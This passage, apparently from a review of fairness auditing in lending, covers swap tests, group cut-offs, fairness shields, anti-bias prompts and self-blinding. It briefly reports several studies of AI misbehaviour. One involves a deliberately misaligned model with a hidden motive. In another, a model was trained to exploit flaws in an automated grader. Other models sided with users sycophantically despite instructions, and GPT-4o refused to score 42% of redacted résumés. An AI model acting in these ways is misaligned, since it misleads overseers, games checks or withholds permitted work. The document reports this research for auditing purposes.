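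A text that mentions a loan applicant's sex would show only that the information is present in the model, as a probe would. Testing whether the information affects the decision requires changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this kind of test on a model writing a poem, where the texts indicated that it was planning to end a line with "rabbit". They edited the text to say "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The rhyme changed about half of the time. The same procedure could in principle test whether a representation of an applicant's sex affects a loan decision, but at that success rate, an unchanged decision would be only weak evidence that it doesn't.

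The texts also contain invented details. They may name a king whom the passage never mentions, though usually one from the right dynasty. A reader can check such a detail against the passage, but can't check a claim about the model's reasons that way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, advises looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other methods. It also reports a test in which an automated auditor tried to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% without it. The computation required is another obstacle, because the tool writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it translates.

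Related tools read individual concepts from a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that filters out spurious readings, but present it as preliminary. Lindsey argues that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly, because written reasoning may reveal less as models grow more capable.

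### What a self-report can contribute

The best argument for asking a model about itself is that its answer may include a factor nobody thought to test. Swap tests and monitors cover only the factors and groups that someone chose in advance. The pipeline of Arcuschin and colleagues widens the search, but the model that suggests factors reads the applications without seeing how the tested model treats them. A self-report could draw on what the tested model has learned. Shenoy and colleagues questioned a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in an automated grader. This training had given the model dozens of odd habits. Its answers disclosed 2 of 52 habits without the adapter and 16 with it. The answers never stated the aim that connected the habits, but an auditor could test for each of the 16.

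A model's false reports about its factors do limited harm if auditors use them only as leads to test. If a report lists the applicant's hobbies as a factor, the auditor can add and remove hobbies in a few thousand applications and see whether decisions change. A wrong lead wastes the effort of a test, which is a small loss compared with missing a real factor.

Plunkett and colleagues have shown that a model's report of why it made a decision sometimes draws on access to the causes, at least for large weights that researchers trained into the model. But a self-report may also be a plausible explanation produced without any such access. This objection is stronger for prohibited factors, because a plausible explanation of a loan decision mentions income and debts and leaves out religion. A model could give that explanation whether or not it had access to the causes.

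This makes an admission far more informative than a denial. As an invented example, suppose that half of the models on the market rely on religion. When asked, 5% of those models say they rely on it, and 1% of the other models say the same. An admission then raises the probability that a model relies on religion from 50% to 83%, while a denial lowers it only to 49%. The pattern will be similar whenever nearly all models deny using the factor.

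A lender can therefore add the factors its model names to the list for swap tests, but it should keep every prohibited factor on that list whatever the model answers. The same applies to factors named in the chain of thought, which is easier to collect because the model writes it anyway. In self-blinding, a fresh copy of the model decides on a redacted version of the case. This doesn't require the model to report how much weight it gave each factor, though someone still has to decide what to redact.

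## What can be corrected automatically after an alarm?

After an alarm, a lender can change how it turns its model's output into decisions without retraining the model. Software can make most of these corrections automatically. Retraining can take weeks, and a lender that rents its model usually can't retrain it at all.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

The simplest correction gives each group its own cut-off. In the notation of *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), with $f(X)$ as the score and $\tau_g$ as the cut-off for group $g$, the rule is

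$$\hat{Y}=1 \text{ if } f(X)\ge\tau_g, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

To approve a share $q$ of applicants in every group, the lender sets each threshold $\tau_g$ at the score that a share $q$ of that group's recent applicants met or exceeded. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) uses the overall approval rate as $q$, so the total number of approvals stays about the same.

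Suppose a second invented lender approves anyone with 60 points or more and receives 1,000 applications from each group.

| Score | Group A | Group B | Share who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | 500 | 300 | 90% |
| 60 to 69 | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| 50 to 59 | 100 | 100 | 60% |
| Below 50 | 300 | 500 | 30% |

The lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and 50% of applicants overall. Raising group A's cut-off to 70 and lowering group B's to 50 brings both groups' approval rates to 50%.

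| Rule | Approved, A / B | Good payers approved, A / B | Defaulters approved, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for everyone | 60% / 40% | 78% / 63% | 22% / 11% |
| 70 for A, 50 for B | 50% / 50% | 66% / 73% | 16% / 20% |
| 50 for B, lottery for A's 60 to 69 | 56% / 50% | 73% / 73% | 19% / 20% |

Good payers in group A were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a loan than good payers in group B, but with the new cut-offs they are 7 points less likely. The lender now refuses 100 people from group A whom it would previously have approved, 80 of whom would have repaid. It approves 100 more people from group B, 60 of whom will repay. Defaults therefore rise from 120 to 140 per 1,000 loans.

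The last rule, which equalises approval rates among good payers, approves about 60% of group A's applicants with 60 to 69 points, chosen at random. Real correction software also makes some decisions at random. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested the tool ThresholdOptimizer and found that its results differed between identical runs until the random numbers were fixed. With such a tool, the same application could be refused on one run and approved on the next.

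A correction can also equalise rates while treating every group worse. One of Narla's models predicted defaults on loans from Lending Club, an online lender, and flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest. The correction brought that ratio to 0.97, but the share of borrowers flagged rose from under 4% to about 40% in all four groups, although only 20% of the loans defaulted. Part of this rise occurred because the correction tool was set to choose cut-offs that maximised a different measure of accuracy from the original model's.

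### Adjusting scores to a common distribution

A lender that also uses scores to set interest rates may want to align the scores themselves. If an applicant's rank within their own group is $r$, and $Q_g(r)$ is the score at that rank in group $g$, the adjusted score for two groups of equal size is

$$s'=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[Q_A(r)+Q_B(r)\big]$$

In the example, the median score is 70 in group A and 50 in group B, and the adjustment changes both to 60. A single cut-off of 60 then gives the same decisions as separate cut-offs of 70 and 50. The adjustment also closes the approval gap at every other cut-off and brings the quantile measure of Ghosh and colleagues to zero in every bin. But it still requires each applicant's group, and it treats two people with the same original score differently if they belong to different groups.

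### Averaging over counterfactual versions

Another correction runs the model on several versions of the same application and averages the scores. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, do this for models that take a protected attribute as an input:

$$\hat{f}(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x,0)+f(x,1)\big]$$

Here 0 and 1 are the two values of the attribute, and $x$ is everything else. The lender doesn't need to know which value is true. Across three datasets and three types of classifier, averaging reduced the demographic parity gap by at most 38% and kept accuracy within half a point of the original. Arévalo and Oliva acknowledge that the other columns can still act as proxies. In the census data, for instance, education and marital status are correlated with sex.

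The postcode scorer has no race column, so this method would leave it unchanged. Averaging over both postcodes would work better, because everyone would lose 5 points and postcode would no longer matter. If middling applicants' finances are evenly spread between 60 and 69, the lender would approve 65% of each group, but it would reject half of the middling applicants wherever they lived, unless it also lowered the cut-off by 5 points.

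Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, change everything in the application that the person's group affects. They weight each prediction by how common that group is:

$$\hat{f}(x,a)=P(a)\,f(x,a)+P(a')\,f(x_{a'},a')$$

Here $a$ is the person's group, $a'$ is the other group, and $x_{a'}$ is the application as it would read if the person belonged to $a'$. They prove that if $f$ is the most accurate predictor possible, this average is the most accurate predictor that gives a person and their counterfactual the same score. The proof assumes that the counterfactuals are correct. If they are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, and the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, group membership can still shift the average by up to $L\varepsilon$. This bound is of little use for a scorer that subtracts 10 points at a postcode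 boundary, because a small error there can change the score by 10 points.

### Fairness shields

Even with the right cut-offs, approval rates will differ between groups by chance in any one month. A fairness shield is software that tracks decisions as they arrive and changes some of them to keep this gap within a bound. In *Fairness Shields* (2024), Cano, Henzinger and colleagues look for the shield that guarantees a gap of at most $\kappa$ after $T$ decisions at the lowest expected cost. For each applicant, the shield receives the applicant's group, the model's recommendation and the cost $c$ of overriding it.

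The algorithm works backwards from the last decision. Let $v(h)$ be the lowest expected future cost after a history $h$. At the end, $v(h)$ is 0 if the gap is within the bound and infinite if it isn't. Before that,

$$v(h)=\sum_x \theta(x)\,\min\big\{v(h,x,\text{keep}),\; c+v(h,x,\text{flip})\big\}$$

where $\theta(x)$ is the probability that the next applicant has group, recommendation and cost $x$. When an applicant arrives, the shield takes whichever option has the lower total.

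Suppose the gap between two groups' approval rates must be at most 10 percentage points after 20 decisions. The lender has approved 6 of 10 applicants from group A and 4 of 9 from group B. The last applicant is from group B, and the model recommends refusal. A refusal would leave a gap of 20 points, so the shield approves the applicant, which brings the gap to 10. If the lender had approved only 3 of the first 9 applicants from group B, neither decision would have met the limit, so the shield has to plan ahead and sometimes intervene earlier.

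For demographic parity, the algorithm needs only four counts (applicants and approvals in each group) instead of the full history. Computing a shield for 100 decisions took about a second. Cano and colleagues tested shields in simulations with four datasets, including census and credit records. Models with a shield never broke the bound, while models without one broke it in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, which compares the groups' approval rates among people who deserve approval.

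Many of those violations may have been due to chance. With 50 applicants per group and a true approval rate of 50% in both, the gap in observed approval rates exceeds 10 points about 27% of the time. In those cases, a shield would override the decisions of an unbiased model. At a 10-point bound, these shields reduced accuracy by less than 9% in every demographic parity test, but by over 50% for equal opportunity in the German credit data.

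A lender that restarts the same shield each month can still end up with a gap in approval rates over several months. Suppose it approves 10% of both groups in January and 90% in February, and group A makes up 10 of 100 applicants in January and 90 of 100 in February. Neither month has a gap, but over the two months the lender approves 82% of group A and 18% of group B. Shields that accounted for all past decisions at the start of each period stayed within the demographic parity bound in every run, while shields that restarted did so in about 96% of runs.

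In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) replace deterministic overrides with random ones that become more likely as the imbalance grows. If $d$ is the distance from the target, the probability of flipping a decision that would increase $d$ might be $\alpha d^\beta$. With $\alpha=4$ and $\beta=2$, that is 4% at a distance of 10 points and 36% at 30 points. In tests with 500 applicants and a bound of 15 points, the average final gap was 2.6 points after about 25 overrides. The earlier shields that took past decisions into account made only 6 overrides and ended with a gap of 7.2 points.

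The gap is smaller, but a random draw can now decide whether an individual gets a loan. US credit law entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, and a lender would struggle to justify a refusal decided by the draw.

### Referring cases to a person

Software can send a case to a reviewer instead of changing the decision. In the 60%/40% example, referring everyone with 50 to 69 points would send 400 of 2,000 applications to staff. Most alarms from monitors that flag individual decisions can be false, so these monitors are better used for referrals than for overrides. A mistaken override can deny someone a loan, which is worse than wasting a reviewer's time.

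Reviewers can be biased too. The postcode scorer learned its penalty from loan officers, so sending cases back to those officers could restore it. The lender should hide the postcode from them and monitor their decisions as well. Cano and colleagues suggest using a shield to correct the model's recommendation before a human expert sees it, but the expert could still undo the correction.

### Equal outcomes from an unchanged score

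Separate cut-offs and shields can close a gap while the score still relies on the prohibited factor. For example, if the first lender kept its postcode penalty but lowered group B's cut-off to 53, that group's approval rate would rise to 74%, the same as group A's. But an applicant in South with finances of 65 would then get the loan only if they belonged to group B, so the lender would be using the protected attribute directly as well as the proxy.

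A shield can also act in the wrong cases. If group B's stronger finances offset the penalty, there is no gap, so the shield does nothing. If the lender drops the penalty and group B has weaker finances, a shield with a 10-point bound would have to change about 200 of 2,000 decisions to narrow the 30-point gap, even though the scorer ignores postcode.

A lender might still want to narrow that last gap, for instance because past discrimination caused the difference in finances, but that is a different aim from removing reliance on prohibited factors. After an alarm, the lender should run a swap test on the suspected factors before choosing a correction.

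### Is a group-specific correction lawful?

In the United States, the main objection to separate cut-offs is that they are disparate treatment, since two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their group. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) treats them as unlawful in many regulated fields and uses one cut-off for everyone. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

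Fear of a disparate-impact claim is a weak justification. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, though it has no specific clause on cut-offs. It permits special-purpose credit programmes under certain conditions, but a hidden cut-off in an ordinary scorer is unlikely to qualify.

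One argument for separate cut-offs is that a common cut-off is fair only if the score means the same thing for everyone. If group B's applicants with 55 points repay as often as group A's with 65, a common cut-off holds group B to a higher standard. Another argument is that separate cut-offs can achieve fairness with less loss of accuracy. On US census data, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) found that applying separate cut-offs to one good score matched or beat other methods of trading accuracy for fairness. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) finds that separate cut-offs achieve the best possible trade-offs for a wide range of fairness measures. It also gives an example in which a training method produced such cut-offs without access to the protected attribute. A ban on open use of the attribute may therefore lead to the same treatment through proxies, where it is harder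 to detect.

The accuracy argument doesn't overcome the legal objection, because the ban on disparate treatment has no general exception for efficient discrimination. The argument about what scores mean is stronger, but a lender that knows why a score understates one group's ability to repay can usually correct the cause, for example by removing the postcode penalty.

European law permits some positive action but restricts automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that gave equally qualified women automatic priority for certain jobs. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that let the employer consider a male candidate's individual circumstances. A cut-off that software applies without exception looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*.

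### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A less discriminatory alternative is a model or practice that serves the same business purpose with a smaller disparity between groups. In a US disparate-impact case about employment, a plaintiff can win by showing that such an alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Different models can predict almost equally well and still disagree about individuals, so a less discriminatory model often exists. To look for one, developers train many models with different inputs and settings, discard the inaccurate ones and compare the disparities of the rest. They need group labels for this comparison, but the model they choose applies the same rule to everyone.

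For the first invented lender, a correction is quick to find. When the groups' finances are equal, removing the penalty raises the approval rate to 80% in both groups, and the lender loses no useful information about repayment.

In a larger search, the selected model's gap will look smaller than it is. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, each measured with a standard error of 2.2 points. If the errors were independent, the best model would appear to have a gap of about 4.5 points. Testing all the models on the same applicants makes the errors more alike and the effect smaller, but the developers should still measure the selected model again on new data. They should also run swap tests on it, because it may have narrowed the gap by using proxies to favour one group.

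This approach is legally safer than separate cut-offs, but it still carries some risk because a critic can object that the developers chose the model for its effect on racial groups. Now that the CFPB has dropped the effects test, lenders' legal reasons to search come mainly from state laws and the Fair Housing Act.

### How the correction loop can go wrong

Software that corrects every measured gap in approval rates can create real gaps. Suppose there is no real gap between two groups, and a lender decides 500 applications from each group every month. With approval rates near 50%, chance alone typically produces a measured gap of about 3 percentage points. If the software adjusts the cut-offs to cancel it, the lender starts the next month with a real gap of that size in the opposite direction. Cancelling only half of the measured gap each month would reduce the typical real gap to about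 1.8 points, but real gaps from other causes would take longer to correct.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends checking whether sampling noise could explain a disparity before calling it a violation. Delayed outcomes require similar caution. If defaults take a year to appear, a monthly correction based on error rates could repeat the same adjustment a dozen times before the effect of the first showed up in the data.

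Narla's results also suggest that small gaps are risky to correct. The tool narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases that started above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 that started below 5. The evidence on small gaps is thin, because one of the three increases was only 0.1 points and the other two came from farm loans grouped by type of business. Four of the five failures on large gaps disappeared once Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, one of which had a single member.

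Corrections also change the data that developers later use to retrain the model. In the 60%/40% example, with a common cut-off of 60, 11.7% of group A's loans and 12.5% of group B's default. With separate cut-offs, the rates are 10% and 18%, although nobody's ability to repay has changed. A model retrained with good financial data could account for this, but one with poor data might associate group B's postcodes with default, lower those applicants' scores and trigger another correction. Cano and colleagues assume in their 2024 paper that past decisions don't affect who applies later, and leave such feedback for future work.

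The lender should therefore record the model's original recommendation alongside the final decision. A shield can keep the gap in final decisions steady while the model gets worse, so a lender that monitors only those decisions could miss the problem. With both records, it would see the number of overrides rising.

Closing a gap between two groups can also hurt people within one of them. In the 60%/40% example, suppose women make up half of group A's applicants but 80 of the 100 who scored 60 to 69 points. Raising the group's cut-off to 70 would lower the approval rate by 16 percentage points for its women and 4 for its men. A monitor that compares only groups A and B would show the gap closing but would not detect the larger drop for women.

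Correction software can help the wrong group. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested six corrections on student records from a college in Ontario. The model predicts which students will succeed, so that advisers can contact the rest. Two of the corrections treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. When students were grouped by residency, the smallest group was international students, whom the model already predicted to succeed more often than domestic students. One correction widened this gap from 16 to 21 percentage points. The other raised the share of struggling international students whom the model missed from 56% to 77%. When the researchers instead used the measured disparity to identify the disadvantaged group, the first correction narrowed the gap.

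## Can a language model correct itself when told to ignore a factor?

A lender that uses a language model can add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ignore race and sex, which is simpler than setting new cut-offs or using a shield. Early tests of such instructions were promising. Later tests compared the model's answers with those it gives without any information about race or sex, and found that the instructions often moved the answers further from that baseline.

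### Early results with instructions

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). On BBQ, the benchmark of questions about social stereotypes, asking the largest model for an unbiased answer cut its bias score by about 43%, and having it first write about how to avoid stereotypes cut the score by about 84%. Self-correction appeared at 22 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that models of that size follow instructions better and have learned from their training text what people mean by bias.

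In another test, a law professor asks the model whether to admit a student to a class, and the researchers changed only the student's race. With no instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than a white one. With an instruction to be fair and written reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student. With the instruction alone, the gap changed as the model received more training on human feedback, from 15 points against Black students after 50 training steps to near zero at about 600 and 10 points in their favour after 1,000. If the instruction had removed race from the decision, the gap would have been zero throughout. Instead, it seems to have pushed decisions in one direction, by an amount that brought the gap near zero at only one stage of training.

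Every gender and race effect that Arcuschin and colleagues detected favoured women or minorities. They suggest that later models may have overcorrected in training, before anyone gives them an instruction, but they have no direct evidence for this.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tried more instructions on a wider range of decisions. They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa, and filled in different ages, races and genders to make 9,450 prompts. Claude 2.0 tended to favour women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and to disfavour people over 60. They measured these effects in logits. The logit of a probability $p$ is the natural logarithm of its odds:

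$$\text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% has a logit of 1, and 98% has a logit of about 3.9. A negative logit means "no" is more likely than "yes".

Two of the best instructions were a statement that discrimination is illegal and a request to imagine a redacted profile and decide as if the model had seen only that. Each reduced the average effect to about 0.15 logits, which would turn a 50% chance of approval into 54%. The decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with those the model made without the instruction, so Tamkin and colleagues considered the trade-off good.

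The correlation is weak evidence that the instructions worked as intended. It compares the new decisions with the original ones, which race and age had already influenced. It is also unaffected by shifts that are the same for every answer. If an instruction added 3 logits to every answer, the correlation would be 1, even though many refusals would have become approvals.

Researchers have since disagreed about how real this self-correction is. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes from models' behaviour and internal activations that the models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable, and finds that performance settles at a stable level when the user repeats the instruction over several rounds. But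 a stable answer can still differ from the one the model would have given without information about the factor.

### Measuring the distance from a blinded answer

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) removed race and gender from each case and recorded the model's response. They used this response as the standard and checked how close the model came to it when given the full case.

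Christian and Mazor began with the scenarios from 2023 but found serious flaws in them. The language model that wrote the prompts had varied the wording along with the person's race, gender and age. In 91% of the sets of prompts that should have differed only by race, other words differed too. For example, a 60-year-old white woman applying to join the military was described as "elderly", while a Hispanic woman of the same age was described as "young". Some of the effects measured in 2023 may therefore be due to wording. Christian and Mazor dropped five scenarios, including two in which "yes" was bad for the person, and rewrote the other 65 as fixed templates. Filling in each template with two genders and four races produced 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts, the blinded baseline, left out race and gender and used "they".

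The tests covered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from 2025. The table gives the average distance, in logits, between a model's answer and its blinded answer to the same scenario.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full case, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Full case, told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Full case, told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
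| Full case, asked what it would decide if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Full case, then a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, but the instructions also reduced most of the differences between groups. Both models still favoured Black people under the first three instructions, and Qwen2.5-7B still favoured women under two of them. When the conversation included the redacted version, no significant difference by race or gender remained.

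The two measures can disagree because one compares groups with each other and the other compares each answer with the blinded one. Suppose the invented lender now uses a language model, which gives a certain applicant a logit of −1, or a 27% chance of approval, when the applicant's group is hidden. When the group is shown, the logit is −0.5 (38%) for group A and −1.5 (18%) for group B. The gap between the groups is 1 logit, and each answer is 0.5 from the blinded one. An instruction to ignore the group then raises both answers to +2 (88%). The gap is now zero, but each answer is 3 logits from the blinded one. An applicant who would probably be refused with the group hidden is now very likely to get the loan.

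In the experiment, asking the models what they would decide if they didn't know race and gender made "yes" much more likely, especially where the blinded answer was "no". Averages can also hide effects that point in opposite directions. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits with no instruction, but favoured women by 1.95 logits when asked to decide as if it didn't know race and gender.

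However, the distances don't measure how many decisions changed. Moving from 5 to 14 logits is a large change, but it only raises the probability of "yes" from 99.3% to almost 100%. Part of the distance may also come from the wording of the instruction rather than race or gender. Adding the same instruction to the redacted cases would measure that part. The models had to answer in one word, so these results don't show what they would have decided after writing out their reasoning.

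### Sending the case to a fresh copy

A person can't forget an applicant's race, but a language model can send the case to a copy of itself that never received that information. Christian and Mazor call this self-blinding. It has four steps:

1. The model reads the full case and writes a version without the prohibited factors.
2. It sends this version to a fresh copy of itself, which has no access to the earlier conversation.
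3. The copy's answer comes back, so the model has both the full case and the blinded decision.
4. The model either defers to the copy or overrides it.

The researchers gave each model a tool for querying a fresh copy of itself and let it choose whether to use the tool. With no instruction about bias, GPT-4.1 used it in 3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B almost never did. Telling the models to ignore race and gender raised this to 24% for GPT-4.1 and 30% for Qwen2.5-7B. When asked what they would decide if they didn't know the person's race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 35% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 8%. Telling them not to discriminate, which is wording a lender might well choose, had almost no effect.

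The redactions were often incomplete. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but when told to ignore them it left gendered pronouns in 33% of its queries. Qwen2.5-7B left them in 78% and stated the gender in 16%. GPT-4.1 sent a query in 24% of cases under that instruction, so it sent one without gendered pronouns in only about 16% of all cases (24% × 67%). Some queries also left out the question, as if the copy could read the earlier conversation.

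The researchers then supplied correct redactions themselves and tested only the last step. If $b$ is the probability that the blinded copy answers "yes", and $d_1$ and $d_0$ are the probabilities that the model answers "yes" after the copy has said "yes" or "no", the final probability is

$$p(\text{yes})=b\,d_1+(1-b)\,d_0$$

For example, if the copy answers "yes" 30% of the time and the model follows it 95% of the time whichever answer it gives, the model's final rate of "yes" is 0.285 + 0.035 = 32%. Both models mostly followed the copy. Under each of the three instructions, their answers were now closer to the blinded answers than with no instruction, and no significant difference between groups remained.

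Much of this success follows from the design. The copy can't use information it doesn't have, so the only uncertainty was whether the model would adopt its answer. A lender that already has a good redaction could use the copy's decision directly. The model's own redaction could still be useful for free text, where fixed rules may miss a passing mention of a church or a pregnancy, but these two models did that step badly.

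### What an override reveals

Letting the model make the final decision does have the advantage that every override leaves a record. The redacted prompt, the blinded answer and the final answer are all available as text, whereas an ordinary decision doesn't show what the model would have done without the prohibited factor.

Christian and Mazor used such records to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning, and always included both people's accounts in full. They varied only the order of the accounts and the labels showing which side was the user's. Labeling a position as the user's raised support for it by 16.1 logits in Qwen2.5-7B and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 overcorrected, showing a bias of 5.9 logits against the user.

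The blinded copy received the same accounts labelled with letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 deferred to the copy in 83% of cases when the copy's answer favoured the user and in 76% when it didn't. For Qwen2.5-7B the published rates are 94% and 89%, but the same paper gives an overall rate of 85%, which should lie between them. Christian and Mazor infer that both models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because both favoured the user despite being told not to and having received an unbiased answer.

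The models had the blinded answer, so they can't have favoured the user merely because they couldn't work out what they would have decided blind. This doesn't establish that they knew they were favouring the user. GPT-4.1 overrode 17% of the answers that favoured the user and 24% of the others, so only the difference of about 7 points needs an explanation involving the user. Some of the other overrides may be errors in translating "Person D" back into "You" or "Them".

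A simple calculation can reproduce the remaining difference without assuming any knowledge of bias. Suppose the copy's answer adds 1.37 logits towards agreeing with the copy, and the label "my side" adds 0.22 logits in favour of the user. The model then defers 83% of the time when the copy sides with the user and 76% when it doesn't. The label would have the same kind of effect as before, only much smaller. Better evidence of such knowledge would be written reasons for overrides that mention pleasing the user, or an internal representation of favouritism that changes the decision when researchers alter it.

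The record is useful to a lender either way. If the model overrides the copy's refusals three times as often for group A as for group B, it may be relying on something the redaction removed. But group A might simply have more borderline cases, so the lender should swap the group in those applications and run them again.

### Tests on newer models

The evidence on newer models covers instructions and blinding but not the full procedure with overrides. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of emergency patients on a five-level scale. The study used 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions based on hospital records. The two descriptions in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name.

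Telling Gemini 3 Flash to ignore demographics cut the gap between men and women in urgent ratings from 2.1 percentage points to 0.6, but the share of pairs that received two different ratings stayed at 11.7%. As with GPT-4.1, the group average improved but individual cases did not. The instruction raised the share of differing pairs from 12.7% to 34.3% in Mistral Small 3.2 and from 9.9% to 38.1% in GPT-4.1 Nano. Young and Matthews interpret these increases as greater sensitivity to gender, but some of the change may be noise, because they resubmitted identical inputs only to Gemini 3 Flash.

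The blinding results suggest the noise can be large. With name, age and gender removed, the two descriptions in a pair are identical, so different ratings must come from randomness in the model or a failed redaction. Gemini 3 Flash gave different ratings to 0.5% of these pairs, about the same as when it received one input twice. Nemotron 3 Super did so for 63.5%. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 11.9%, compared with 12.0% before blinding, so most of its differing pairs in the ordinary test could be noise. Noise less easily explains why DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man in that test, a ratio that fell to 1.00 with blinding.

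Young and Matthews also offer weak evidence that age accounts for part of this bias. A ratio of 1.25 remained when they removed name and gender but kept age, but that test compared redacted cases with the originals instead of with each other, and both patients in a pair have the same age. They have clearer evidence that asking for step-by-step reasoning, which had helped in 2023, reduced agreement with the hospital's own ratings in all five models. Gemini 3 Flash put 93% of patients in the most urgent category.

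Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. On a 10-point scale, a woman's name raised the score by 0.16 points on average. When the models were told to disregard name and gender, the difference was still 0.14 points, not a significant change. Removing the name necessarily eliminated nearly the whole effect, because the résumés for men and women were then identical. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording, so a different instruction might work better, but Karvonen and Marks had also found such prompts unreliable in realistic hiring tests.

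*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) found that anti-bias prompts sometimes increased disparities in mortgage lending. The prompts also made models more likely to give "Other" as the reason for refusing applicants from minority neighbourhoods, a vague reason that is hard to contest.

None of these studies let a model query a copy of itself, so the rates of tool use, redaction and deference come only from two models that are old by late 2026. Newer models may redact much more reliably.

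### What blinding leaves in place

Even dedicated redaction software misses some personal details. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) tested a CV-sorting tool already in use on 300 CVs. The tool removed every email address but only 87.9% of phone numbers. At first it found no name at all when there was a middle initial, as in "Ada K. Lovelace". After a fix it removed 96.6% of surnames, which would still leave the surname in about 34 of every 1,000 CVs. The harm was probably small, because swapping names moved a score by only about 0.6 points out of 100.

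Ordinary words can also reveal a protected attribute. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), researchers removed names from German résumés written by language models and made the language gender-neutral, but a simple classifier could still predict gender well. The neutral word *Fachkraft* (specialist) pointed to a woman's résumé in all 30 runs for each of three model families. Ethnicity was much harder to predict. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) describes a method that hides gene names from a model, but points out that a single number can still identify a gene. In colorectal cancer, a mutation rate of 42% effectively identifies KRAS. Cuccarese therefore has the analyst list such clues in advance and decide whether to adjust, group or remove them.

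A blinded copy can also be unfair without inferring anyone's group, because it still applies any penalty the model has learned for a proxy, such as the one on South postcodes. Christian and Mazor treat the blinded answer as the fair one, which is reasonable only if the remaining inputs are legitimate.

Some decisions depend on attributes such as age, which matters in emergency medicine. Removing age, name and gender reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's agreement with the hospital's ratings from 0.54 to 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. Instructions to avoid bias can also lead a model to ignore relevant differences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on questions such as whether to raise the share of Black Americans among university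 teachers. Models almost always matched the benchmark's answers better when asked first whether different treatment was justified, and then for a decision, than when asked to remove bias from their first answer. The benchmark's answers are contested, since many people reject affirmative action. A lender can't rely on a general instruction to be fair, because the model may not apply the definition of fairness that the law requires.

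Self-blinding also takes more time and money. The model redacts the application, the copy processes the redacted version, and the model then makes a final decision, so each application needs about three calls instead of one. Redaction can also cause failures. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced candidates' names with a placeholder, GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés. If ordinary software redacted each application and the model received only that version, each application would need only about one call. The lender would lose the record of overrides, but the model could no longer override a blinded decision.

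## Can reliance be removed by changing the model itself?

Redaction and self-blinding keep a prohibited factor out of a model's input, but the model can still infer it from ordinary words. A lender that runs its own copy of a model can instead look for the factor in the model's activations and remove it there, whichever words it was inferred from. This requires access to the activations, which a lender doesn't have if it rents a model and receives only text.

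### Finding an attribute in the activations

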